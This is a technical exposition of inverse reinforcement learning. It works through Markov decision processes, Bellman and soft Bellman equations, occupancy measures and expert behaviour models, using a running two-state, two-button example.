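# The Formal Setup of Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Experts, Rewards and Demonstrations

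## Markov decision processes and the problem of choosing actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent was pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the task is to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This section starts with ordinary reinforcement learning because IRL takes its vocabulary and most of its mathematics from it.

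The standard model for choosing a sequence of actions is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent makes repeated choices while chance and its own earlier choices change its situation. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, had in mind a factory machine that can produce defective items or break down. At each stage, the operator may keep producing, inspect one of several possible sources of trouble, or replace parts, and wants the decision rule with the lowest expected cost. Skipping an inspection saves money now but may leave the machine in a worse state later, so the operator can't treat each decision separately.

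### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states S and a set of actions A, both finite here. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the initial distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state.

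"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a restriction on the state and not on the world, so the state must include whatever part of the past matters for the future. Bellman's state was the number of items produced since the last inspection of each source of trouble, a piece of history that the operator carries forward for this reason.

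The same chapter gives a small example in which outcomes depend on chance. A robot collects empty cans, and its battery is either high or low. If it searches on a low battery, there is some probability that the battery stays low. Otherwise the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. Waiting is safe but brings in fewer cans than searching, and recharging brings in none.

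From here on, the running example is even simpler and has deterministic transitions. There are two states, A and B, and two buttons. From either state, pressing "left" leads to A and pressing "right" leads to B. The agent earns 0 on every step that begins in A and 1 on every step that begins in B, whichever button it presses. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Because the reward depends on where a step begins, an agent in A that presses "right" earns 0 on that step and its first 1 on the next.

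Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0, only the current step would count, and the agent in the example would have no reason to prefer either button, since neither affects the current step's reward.

### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A random policy assigns each action a probability π(a|s) in state s, and deterministic policies are the special case in which these probabilities are all 0 or 1. The policies here are stationary, so they depend only on the current state, not on the time or the past. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a discounted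 problem this restriction does not reduce the return the agent can achieve.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of reward for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Q^π(s,a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a in s, whatever π recommends there, and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

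V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives one linear equation per state, the Bellman equation for π. For an agent that presses each button with probability one half, the equations are V(A) = 0.45 (V(A) + V(B)) and V(B) = 1 + 0.45 (V(A) + V(B)). Their solution is V(A) = 4.5 and V(B) = 5.5.

The forward problem asks for the best policy, and the corresponding equation has a maximum where the average over actions used to be:

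V*(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The expression in square brackets is Q*(s,a), and an agent acts optimally if in every state it takes an action with the highest Q*. In the example, an agent that stays in B forever collects a discounted reward of 10, so V*(B) = 10. An agent in A does best to move to B, which takes one step without reward, so V*(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values in A are therefore Q*(A,left) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and Q*(A,right) = 9, and those in B are Q*(B,left) = 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 and Q*(B,right) = 10. The optimal action in both states is "right", whose value is 0.9 higher than that of "left".

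V* appears on both sides of its own definition, so it is not obvious that such a function exists or that there is only one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual answer, which treats the right-hand side as an operation that turns one guess at the values into another. Applying the operation to two different guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times its previous size. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it from any starting guess leads there. Starting from zero in the example, the successive guesses for (A, B) are (0, 1), (0.9, 1.9), (1.71, 2.71) and so on. The remaining error shrinks by only a tenth each round, so it takes 44 rounds to bring both values within 0.1 of the true ones.

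Policy iteration, which Rawat and Rust credit to Howard (1960), usually needs far fewer rounds. It starts with a policy, solves that policy's linear Bellman equation exactly, switches to whichever actions now look best, and repeats until nothing changes. If the starting policy is "always left", the values are 0 in A and 1 in B. Because B is worth more, the agent switches to "right" everywhere. The new values are 9 and 10, and no further switch helps. Each round takes a lot of computation in a large problem, since the work of solving the linear system grows with the cube of the number of states. This matters a good deal for IRL because, as Rawat and Rust point out, inference requires solving the decision problem again for each candidate reward.

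There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) conclude in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state. A policy that randomises can do equally well, but only if it chooses among actions that are tied for best.

### Occupancy measures

Values describe a policy from the point of view of one starting state at a time. A second description counts how often the policy leads the agent to each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

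d^π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the probability is for an agent that draws its first state from μ and then follows π. The resulting d is the occupancy measure of π. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this in a few lines. At each step the probabilities of all the pairs sum to 1, so only the sum of the discount weights remains. Many authors rescale d by a factor of 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution.

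With the occupancy measure in hand, the expected discounted reward of a policy from the random start, J(π), is a plain weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) R(s,a)

The transitions, the discounting and the policy affect J only through d, and the reward R enters only as a list of coefficients. For a fixed policy, J is therefore linear in R. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the practical point that this form no longer contains the recursion in the Bellman equation.

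Under the policy "always right", the agent starts in A half the time, presses "right" once and never returns, so d(A,right) = 0.5. The remaining weight, 9.5, falls on (B,right), and both "left" entries are zero. With the reward of the example, J is 9.5, the average of the two starting values 9 and 10. Changing the reward to 1 in A and 0 in B leaves the occupancy measure the same and lowers the policy's score to 0.5, with no new equation to solve. For an agent that presses at random, all four entries are 2.5 and either reward gives a score of 5.

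A fixed policy's score is linear in the reward. The best achievable score is the maximum of these linear functions, one for each policy, and the policy that attains it can change with the reward. Under the swapped reward, the best policy is "always left", which again scores 9.5.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers have to balance: the total weight on a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the weight that flows in from elsewhere,

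Σ_a d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

For B under "always right", the condition is 9.5 = 0.5 + 0.9 × 10. Any table that satisfies the condition in every state belongs to a policy, and dividing d(s,a) by the total for s gives that policy. In states the agent never reaches, the total is zero and the policy can be anything. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes this correspondence from a theorem in Puterman's textbook on MDPs.

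Choosing a policy therefore means solving a linear programme, that is, maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, pair this programme with its dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal score. The dual has one unknown v(s) per state and minimises the μ-weighted average of v subject to v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action. In the example, the binding constraints are v(B) ≥ 1 + 0.9 v(B) and v(A) ≥ 0.9 v(B). The smallest values that satisfy them are v(B) = 10 and v(A) = 9, which are again the optimal values.

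### Entropy regularisation and the softmax policy

In the ordinary problem, a small change in reward can completely change what the optimal agent does. If B gives a reward of r instead of 1, the agent always presses "right" when r is positive, however small, and always presses "left" when r is negative. Cao and colleagues cite this lack of smoothness as one reason for a common modification of the problem that gives the agent a bonus for randomness.

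The measure of randomness is the Shannon entropy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and reaches its highest value, log |A|, when all actions are equally likely. With two buttons and natural logarithms that is 0.693. The entropy-regularised objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step with a weight λ > 0, often called the temperature:

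J_λ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The best policy for this objective has an explicit form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it for λ = 1, and the general case goes the same way. Write V_λ for the optimal value under the new objective and set Q_λ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V_λ(s′). In a given state the agent now has to pick a probability q(a) for each action so as to maximise

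Σ_a q(a) Q_λ(s,a) + λ H(q),

with the probabilities summing to 1. Attach a multiplier η to that constraint, differentiate with respect to q(a), and set the result to zero:

Q_λ(s,a) − λ log q(a) − λ − η = 0

Neither λ nor η depends on the action, so q(a) must be proportional to exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ). Dividing by the total gives the softmax policy,

π_λ(a|s) = exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q_λ(s,a′)/λ).

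Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Nor can the maximum lie at a point where some action has probability zero, because, as *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes, the slope of the entropy becomes infinite there: the first sliver of probability on a neglected action always earns more in entropy than it loses in reward. Putting the softmax probabilities back into the objective makes the Q-terms cancel, and what remains is the soft Bellman equation,

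V_λ(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ).

The right-hand side, a log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most λ log |A|. Kang also proves that the log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in any Q-value, so the argument about shrinking distances still applies and the soft equation also has exactly one solution.

In the example with λ = 1, states A and B offer the same two successors and differ only in their immediate reward, so V_λ(B) = V_λ(A) + 1. The value of "right" therefore exceeds that of "left" by 0.9 in both states, as before. The soft Bellman equation for A becomes V_λ(A) = 0.9 V_λ(A) + log(1 + e^0.9), where the logarithm is about 1.241. This gives V_λ(A) ≈ 12.41 and V_λ(B) ≈ 13.41. In either state, the agent presses "right" with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 0.711.

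| | Ordinary optimum | Soft optimum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V(A), V(B) | 9, 10 | 12.41, 13.41 |
| Q(A,left), Q(A,right) | 8.1, 9 | 11.17, 12.07 |
| Q(B,left), Q(B,right) | 9.1, 10 | 12.17, 13.07 |
| Probability of "right" in A and in B | 1 | 0.711 |
| d(A,left), d(A,right) | 0, 0.5 | 0.90, 2.20 |
| d(B,left), d(B,right) | 0, 9.5 | 1.99, 4.90 |
| Expected discounted reward | 9.5 | 6.90 |

The soft values include the entropy bonus, so they are higher than the ordinary values even though the soft agent collects less reward. Averaged over the two starting states, the soft optimum scores 12.91, of which 6.90 is reward and 6.01 is entropy. On the same objective, "always right" scores 9.5, all of it reward, and pressing at random scores 11.93, of which 5 is reward.

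The temperature λ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. At λ = 0.1 the agent presses "right" more than 99.9 per cent of the time and V_λ(A) is 9.0001, which for most purposes is ordinary optimality. At λ = 10 the probability of "right" falls to 0.522, close to a coin flip. Belomestny and colleagues add that where several actions tie for best, the softmax policy tends to an even split among them as λ goes to zero. The size of the reward also affects behaviour. With λ back at 1, a reward of 2 in B raises the probability of "right" to 0.858 and a reward of 0.01 leaves it at 0.502, whereas the ordinary optimal agent would act identically in both cases.

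*Soft Q(λ)* (2026) instead presents entropy regularisation as a penalty for departing from a default policy. When the default is uniform, the penalty equals the negative of the entropy bonus plus a constant, λ log |A| per step. The constant does not change the best policy, but in the example it lowers both values by 6.93, to about 5.48 and 6.48.

The smooth policy loses some reward, and the loss grows with the number of poor actions available. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) calls this the main drawback of softmax policies, since each bad action keeps a small probability and these add up. If the agent in the example had nine more buttons that all did what "left" does, the ordinary optimum would not change. The soft agent at λ = 1 would still value "right" 0.9 above any other button, but it would press it with probability 0.197 instead of 0.711. Whether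 people behave this way is an empirical question that the derivation does not answer.

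## The decision process without its reward, and the inverse problem

Without its reward function, an MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. These describe where each action leads, but not which outcomes are good. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write this reward-free MDP as MDP\R in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and others shorten it to M\R. A lecture at the University of Edinburgh calls it a "controlled Markov process".

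The inverse problem starts from M\R and a record of how some agent behaved in it. That agent is the expert, a word that implies a link between behaviour and reward but no unusual skill. The system that infers the reward is the learner. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem in essentially these terms:

*Given* M\R = (S, A, T, γ, μ), and either the expert's policy π_E or a demonstration set D = {τ₁, …, τ_N}, where each trajectory τ is a sequence of state-action pairs (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), …

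*find* the reward function R̂_E that best explains π_E or D.

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell took it up two years later. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote Ng and Russell's informal version, which is to determine "the reward function being optimized" given measurements of an actor's behaviour over time. This wording assumes that such a function exists and that the actor succeeds in optimising it. Arora and Doshi's "best explains" avoids both assumptions, but their definition does not specify how to judge which explanation is best.

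| | Symbol | In the running example | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | M\R | Two states, two buttons, γ = 0.9, an even chance of starting in A or B | Who knows these things, and how |
| Input | π_E | "Right" in both states | How a reward leads to this policy |
| or input | D | One trajectory: (A,right), (B,right), (B,right) | How much data there is and how accurate it is |
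| Output | R̂_E | For instance, 0 in A and 1 in B | What form a reward may take, when two rewards count as the same, and what "best explains" means |

The choice between π_E and D matters because a policy specifies an action even in states the expert never visits. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presents two algorithms for a learner that knows the whole policy and a third for the more realistic case of finitely many trajectories. In either case, a reward must do more than make the expert's behaviour optimal to count as explaining it, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

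### What the learner takes for granted

Learners usually assume most of M\R, rather than infer it, to reduce the number of unknowns. In the example, the expert's policy consists of two numbers, the probabilities of pressing "right" in A and in B. The reward has four unknown values, one per state-action pair. If the learner knew only which states and actions exist, the transitions would add four unknown probabilities and the discount factor one more. The learner would then have to infer nine unknowns from two numbers. Rawat and Rust make the same comparison for a general MDP and conclude that the policy cannot determine all the unknowns. Fixing the transitions and the discount factor leaves only the four reward values to infer.

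Even the lists of states and actions have to be chosen, and rarely by the expert. In Arora and Doshi's example of a car merging into motorway traffic, the actions include braking and low acceleration, although a driver pressing a pedal doesn't choose from such a list. The forum post *IRL in General Environments* criticizes work on IRL for often not specifying how raw observations become a record of human actions, or which other actions the person could have taken.

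Errors in the states or actions given to the learner can change the reward it infers. Suppose its sensors can't tell state A from state B, so the record shows a single state in which the expert always presses "right". A reward that depends only on the state would be the same for both buttons, so it couldn't explain the expert's preference. A reward that gives 1 for pressing "right" and 0 for pressing "left" could, and the learner would infer that the expert likes pressing "right". An error in the list of actions can be just as misleading. If the expert's "left" button was jammed but the learner's list still included "left", the learner would treat pressing "right" as a choice even though the expert had no alternative.

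The expert may also see the state differently from the learner. When the expert doesn't see the full state, the usual model is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent acts on its beliefs about the state. When the expert sees more than the learner does, its choices can look random to the learner, which is why economists treat the policy as random.

### Known, sampled and logged dynamics

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL treats the system's dynamics as given. A learner that knows the dynamics can solve the MDP for any candidate reward and compare the result with what the expert did. However, it has to solve the MDP again for each candidate, which becomes impractical when there are many states.

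A weaker assumption is that the learner can sample the dynamics by trying an action, in a simulator or in the world, and seeing what happens. Rawat and Rust describe adversarial methods that need only this. These methods train a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its state-action pairs from the expert's. Sampling replaces exact values with estimates, and if the samples come from the real world, the learner has to act there while it still knows little.

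In a still weaker setting, the learner may have only a log of past transitions and no way to try actions itself. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* extends earlier probabilistic methods to unknown dynamics, but no method can learn from a log what the log does not contain. If an expert always presses "right" and reaches state B, the log shows where "right" leads but not where "left" leads. If "left" leads to state A, the expert has repeatedly chosen B over A. If "left" also leads to B, the presses are no evidence of a preference between the states. The log would show which case holds if the expert occasionally pressed "left".

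Rawat and Rust report that methods that match the expert's occupancy measure generally leave the action values undetermined in states the expert never visits. The estimators they describe for logged data avoid this problem through extra assumptions, such as a known reward for one action in each state. One application is to readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to read the next. Their choices depend on what they expect the next episode to contain. Nobody has a convincing formula for that expectation, so the estimator uses the observed sequence of episodes directly. If there were a good formula with few parameters, methods that exploited it would use the data more efficiently.

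Reinforcement learning and economics use the terms "model-free" and "model-based" differently. In reinforcement learning, a "model-free" method uses raw transitions without estimating T. Economists often call a method that works from historical data "model-based", because one could estimate T from that data.

### Whose dynamics they are

A learner that knows how the world works may still be wrong about how the expert thinks it works. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the true probabilities. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) drops this assumption. Its agents act optimally according to an internal model of the task that may be mistaken.

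In the example, a false belief can reverse what the learner infers. Suppose the expert receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, but mistakenly believes that "right" leads to A and never learns otherwise. The expert always presses "right", ends up in B and stays there, with an expected discounted total of 0.5 when 9.5 was possible. A learner that assumes the expert's beliefs are correct infers that the expert prefers B.

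We cannot distinguish a strange reward from a strange belief by behaviour alone, so anyone who drops the assumption must hold something else fixed. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that holds the reward fixed. The researchers assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances of winning. This is reasonable for tennis because the rules make the objective fairly plain, but most uses of IRL have no such rules.

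The learner may also have to act in a world, or with a body, that differs from the expert's. In the earlier version of *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), M\R represents "the dynamics of the expert", while in the published version it models the expert's interaction with the environment. Both versions note that the learner may not know the expert's transition function. The learner needs the expert's dynamics to interpret the demonstrations and its own dynamics to act on the inferred reward, so a difference between the two does no harm as long as the learner does not confuse them.

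In the standard set-up, M\R also leaves out the learner. The expert acts as if nobody were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rules out teaching. They observe that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot how to make one, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are.

### The discount factor and the horizon

Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor γ as known. Without it, the learner in the example cannot determine the size of the difference in reward between B and A. For the soft-optimal expert at λ = 1, the log-odds of pressing "right" equal γ times that difference. If the expert presses "right" with probability 0.711, the log-odds are 0.9, and the learner can infer only this product. A patient expert with a mild preference for B and an impatient one with a strong preference can therefore behave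 identically. An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less, because any positive γ and any positive difference in reward produce "always right".

Recovering the discount factor γ as well as the reward requires further assumptions or data. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers have shown that certain restrictions on the reward are enough when expectations are rational, and that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors.

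The horizon is the number of steps the expert expects the task to last. So far it has been infinite. If the task instead ends after three steps and the record is (A,right), (B,right), (B,left), the last press affects no reward, because the reward on each step depends on where the step begins. The record is therefore consistent with an optimal expert who prefers B. If the task continues after the recording stops, the same press is a mistake for that expert. With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so the learner must include the time left in the state or use a separate policy for each step.

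The optimal action in each state does not depend on the starting distribution μ, and Arora and Doshi leave μ out of their definition of an MDP. But the distribution matters when a method compares average scores or visit counts, since those depend on where trajectories begin.

### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the simplest case, a quantity x changes at the rate ax + bu, where u is the control, and the controller sets u = −kx. The problem is to find weights q and r for which this rule minimises the integral over time of qx² + ru².

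If the minimum cost from x is px², the best control is u = −(bp/r)x, which agrees with the observed rule when p = rk/b. The continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation is q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0, and substituting for p gives

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

With a = b = 1, a rule with k = 3 is optimal when the cost weights deviation three times as heavily as effort (q/r = 3). A rule with k = 1.5 also brings x back to zero, but it would require q/r = −0.75, which rewards deviation, so no cost that penalises both deviation and effort makes it optimal. Behaviour can therefore contradict the assumption of optimality, provided the permitted costs exclude trivial ones such as zero everywhere.

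Economists came to the problem while fitting models to data. In a 1978 study of labour demand, Thomas Sargent modelled firms that pay a cost to change the size of their workforce, and estimated the parameters of their objective from records of employment and wages. Rust (1987) studied a discrete choice much like Bellman's factory machine problem, in which the superintendent of a bus company's maintenance shop decides when to replace engines. Rust used the superintendent's records to estimate how he weighed the cost of a new engine against the cost of running a worn one.

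This work became part of structural econometrics, which estimates the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour to predict how people will respond to unprecedented changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Past sales alone therefore cannot show what a large tax cut would do, but economists can make a prediction using a model of what buyers want.

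Russell and Ng came to the problem from artificial intelligence, wanting models of how humans and animals learn and reward functions for building agents that succeed at a task. Abbeel and Ng illustrate the second motive with driving. They write that they can drive competently but do not trust themselves to specify a reward function for driving well. Rawat and Rust conclude that the economic and machine-learning traditions have converged on similar mathematics despite their separate origins.

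The name "inverse optimal control" comes from the line of work that began with Kalman, and its meaning now depends on the author. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use it as another name for IRL. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, also treats the two as one problem but prefers the older name. He argues that reinforcement learning treats the system under control as unknown, whereas most work on the inverse problem treats it as known, so researchers are inverting optimal control. For Arora and Doshi, inverse optimal control instead means learning a function from states to actions, which need not involve recovering a reward. That usage is hard to reconcile with Kalman's question, whose answer is a cost function.

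### Imitation without a reward

Learning a function from states to actions is usually called behavioural cloning, and it is the most direct form of imitation learning. Imitation learning is any method that uses a teacher's behaviour to improve a system's decisions. IRL is one such method when the learner goes on to optimise the inferred reward, but it can also be used without imitation, for example to predict what a driver will do next.

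Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as inputs and actions as outputs. It needs no transition model, discount factor or theory of why the expert acts. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. Bagnell describes a system that learned to steer a car in a video game from a human player's screen images. It predicted the player's steering well on images from the player's own driving, but each small error moved the car to a place where the player had rarely been, making the next error more likely. If a learner errs with probability ε on familiar inputs, T independent decisions produce Tε errors on average, but when each decision affects the next input, the number can grow with T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of errors is 1 if the decisions are independent and about 37 if every decision after the first error is also wrong.

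Bagnell's remedy doesn't involve a reward, so this is not in itself a case for inferring one. The learned policy drives, the teacher supplies the correct steering angle for each situation the policy gets into, and the system trains again on the enlarged data. In the driving game, ordinary supervised learning failed three or four times per lap, and this procedure brought failures close to zero with the same number of examples. It requires a teacher who remains available to supply the correct angles.

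The better argument for IRL, which Arora and Doshi make following Russell, is that even a modest change in the environment's transitions can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. Suppose someone rewires the two buttons after the demonstrations, so that "left" now leads to B and "right" to A. A clone of the expert still presses "right" and scores 0.5 on the expert's reward. A learner that has inferred a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, and knows about the rewiring, plans again, presses "left" and scores 9.5.

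The advantage depends on which reward the learner inferred. A reward of 1 for pressing "right" explains the original demonstrations equally well, and a learner that inferred it would keep pressing "right" and score 0.5, like the clone. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward. They guarantee that the resulting policy scores nearly as well as the expert's in the M\R where the demonstrations took place, but this guarantee does not cover the rewired buttons.

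## The expert: models of how behaviour follows from a reward

In IRL, an expert is a policy π_E plus an assumption, called the behaviour model, about how that policy follows from a reward R_E. The behaviour model maps a reward and an M\R to the policy, or range of policies, that an expert with that reward would follow. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, count the model as part of the problem statement because an IRL algorithm has to invert it.

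Without a behaviour model, the learner can infer nothing about the expert's reward from its behaviour. Suppose the expert in the running example always presses "right". If it maximises its reward, it prefers B to A. If it confuses gains with losses and minimises its reward, it prefers A to B. If it presses "right" out of habit, its reward could be anything. All three experts produce identical records however long the learner watches, so the learner needs something other than the demonstrations to choose between them.

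### Exact and approximate optimality

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper used the strictest model, in which the expert gets the highest possible score on its own reward:

J(π_E) = max_π J(π)

Such an expert makes no mistakes in any state it reaches. If it ever presses "left" in A, then "left" must be as good as "right" there, and a reward that depends only on the state must be equal in A and B. A single mistake by a driver would rule out a reward that fits a thousand other choices. Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same recorded state typically make different choices, which a model with a single best action can't explain.

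A looser model lets the expert fall short by up to a fixed amount ε:

J(π_E) ≥ max_π J(π) − ε

This limits the total reward the expert loses through mistakes, but not how many mistakes it makes or where it makes them. With ε = 1, an expert who presses "right" with the same probability in both states must do so at least 88.9 per cent of the time. An expert who always presses "right" in B may press "left" in A up to 74 per cent of the time, since it needs to leave A only once. The scale of the reward matters too. If the reward in B is 0.1 instead of 1, "always left" loses only 0.9, so an expert who prefers B could leave it and never return. The model also attaches no probabilities to the policies it allows, so a learner cannot use it to judge which mistakes are likely.

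### Experts who choose by softmax

Softmax models do supply probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary optimal action values:

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s,a)/λ) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q\*(s,a′)/λ)

Researchers call this expert Boltzmann-rational. The soft-optimal (or maximum causal entropy) expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy, so it follows the same formula with the soft values Q_λ in place of Q\*.

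In both models, mistakes that lose more value are rarer. The odds of choosing the worse of two actions are exp(−gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their values and λ is the temperature. With λ = 1 and a gap of 5, the expert chooses the worse action less than 1 per cent of the time. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so doubling both leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged.

The two models differ in how the expert assumes it will act later. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses using Q\*(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards, even though it will go on making mistakes. The soft value Q_λ takes this later randomness into account. In the running example, the gap is 0.9 under both definitions, so both experts press "right" with probability 0.711.

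Adding a third button in B that duplicates "right" makes the two models predict different behaviour in A. The button doesn't increase the reward an expert can collect, so Q\* stays the same and the Boltzmann-rational expert still presses "right" in A with probability 0.711. The soft-optimal expert gets more entropy in B because it can spread its presses over three buttons. This makes B worth more to it, so it presses "right" in A with probability 0.807.

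Rawat and Rust note that the Boltzmann-rational model treats random choice as an error in optimisation, whereas for a soft-optimal expert randomness is part of the objective. They doubt that the second idea describes human psychology, since it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They cite one answer from Matějka and McKay, which is that finding out which option is best takes effort. If entropy measures that effort, softmax choice is the best a person can do. However, this model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence of decisions would require tracking what the person has learned along the way.

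Another defence of the soft-optimal model concerns how the learner chooses among policies, not the expert's tastes. Many policies fit the statistics in a set of demonstrations, and the learner picks the one with the highest entropy so as to assume as little as possible beyond the data. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this choice also minimises the learner's expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, in the worst case over all distributions consistent with the data. "Causal" means that the probability of each action can depend on past and present states but not on future ones, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains.

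### Probabilities for whole trajectories

The causal model dates from 2010. Two years earlier, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had assigned probabilities to whole sequences of decisions instead of single actions. For deterministic transitions and a task of fixed length without discounting, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, the total reward along it:

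P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ_t R(s_t,a_t) / λ )

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when transitions are deterministic. To see why, take a soft-optimal expert with H steps to go. Its values now depend on the time left, so write V_t for the soft value at step t, with V_H = 0. The softmax policy gives action a_t the log-probability (Q_t(s_t,a_t) − V_t(s_t))/λ. With a certain successor, Q_t(s_t,a_t) is R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). Adding up the log-probabilities along the trajectory gives

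log P(τ|s₀) = Σ_t [ R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t) ] / λ = [ Σ_t R(s_t,a_t) − V₀(s₀) ] / λ.

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the return and the starting value remain. All trajectories from s₀ have the same starting value, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return.

Suppose the running example lasts three steps without discounting, λ is 1 and the expert starts in A. The expert earns 1 for each "right" among its first two presses, and the third press does not affect its reward. The trajectory model gives "right, right, right" a probability of e²/(2(1 + e)²), or 0.267. The soft-optimal expert presses "right" with probability 0.731 on each of the first two steps and 0.5 on the third, so its probability of producing the same sequence is also 0.267.

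The cancellation fails when transitions are random, because Q_t contains the average of V_{t+1} over possible successors, while the next term in the sum contains the value of the state the expert reached. Cao and colleagues discuss two ways researchers have extended the trajectory model to this case. The first multiplies the exponential of the return by the probability of the transitions along the trajectory. The second omits those probabilities and applies the exponential formula to every possible trajectory.

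The table compares the models on three small choices at λ = 1 without discounting. Each entry is the probability that the expert takes the second option.

| First option, or second option | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal | Trajectory model, with transition probabilities | Trajectory model, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One road, or a junction leading to two roads; every route pays 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
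| 2 for certain, or a fair coin toss for 4 or 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.883 |
| 2 for certain, or a coin toss that pays 2 either way | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The first choice involves no chance, so the soft-optimal and trajectory models agree and give each of the three routes a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational expert takes the single road half the time and each road beyond the junction a quarter of the time, although all three routes have the same reward. Rawat and Rust call this tendency to favour paths with fewer branches label bias.

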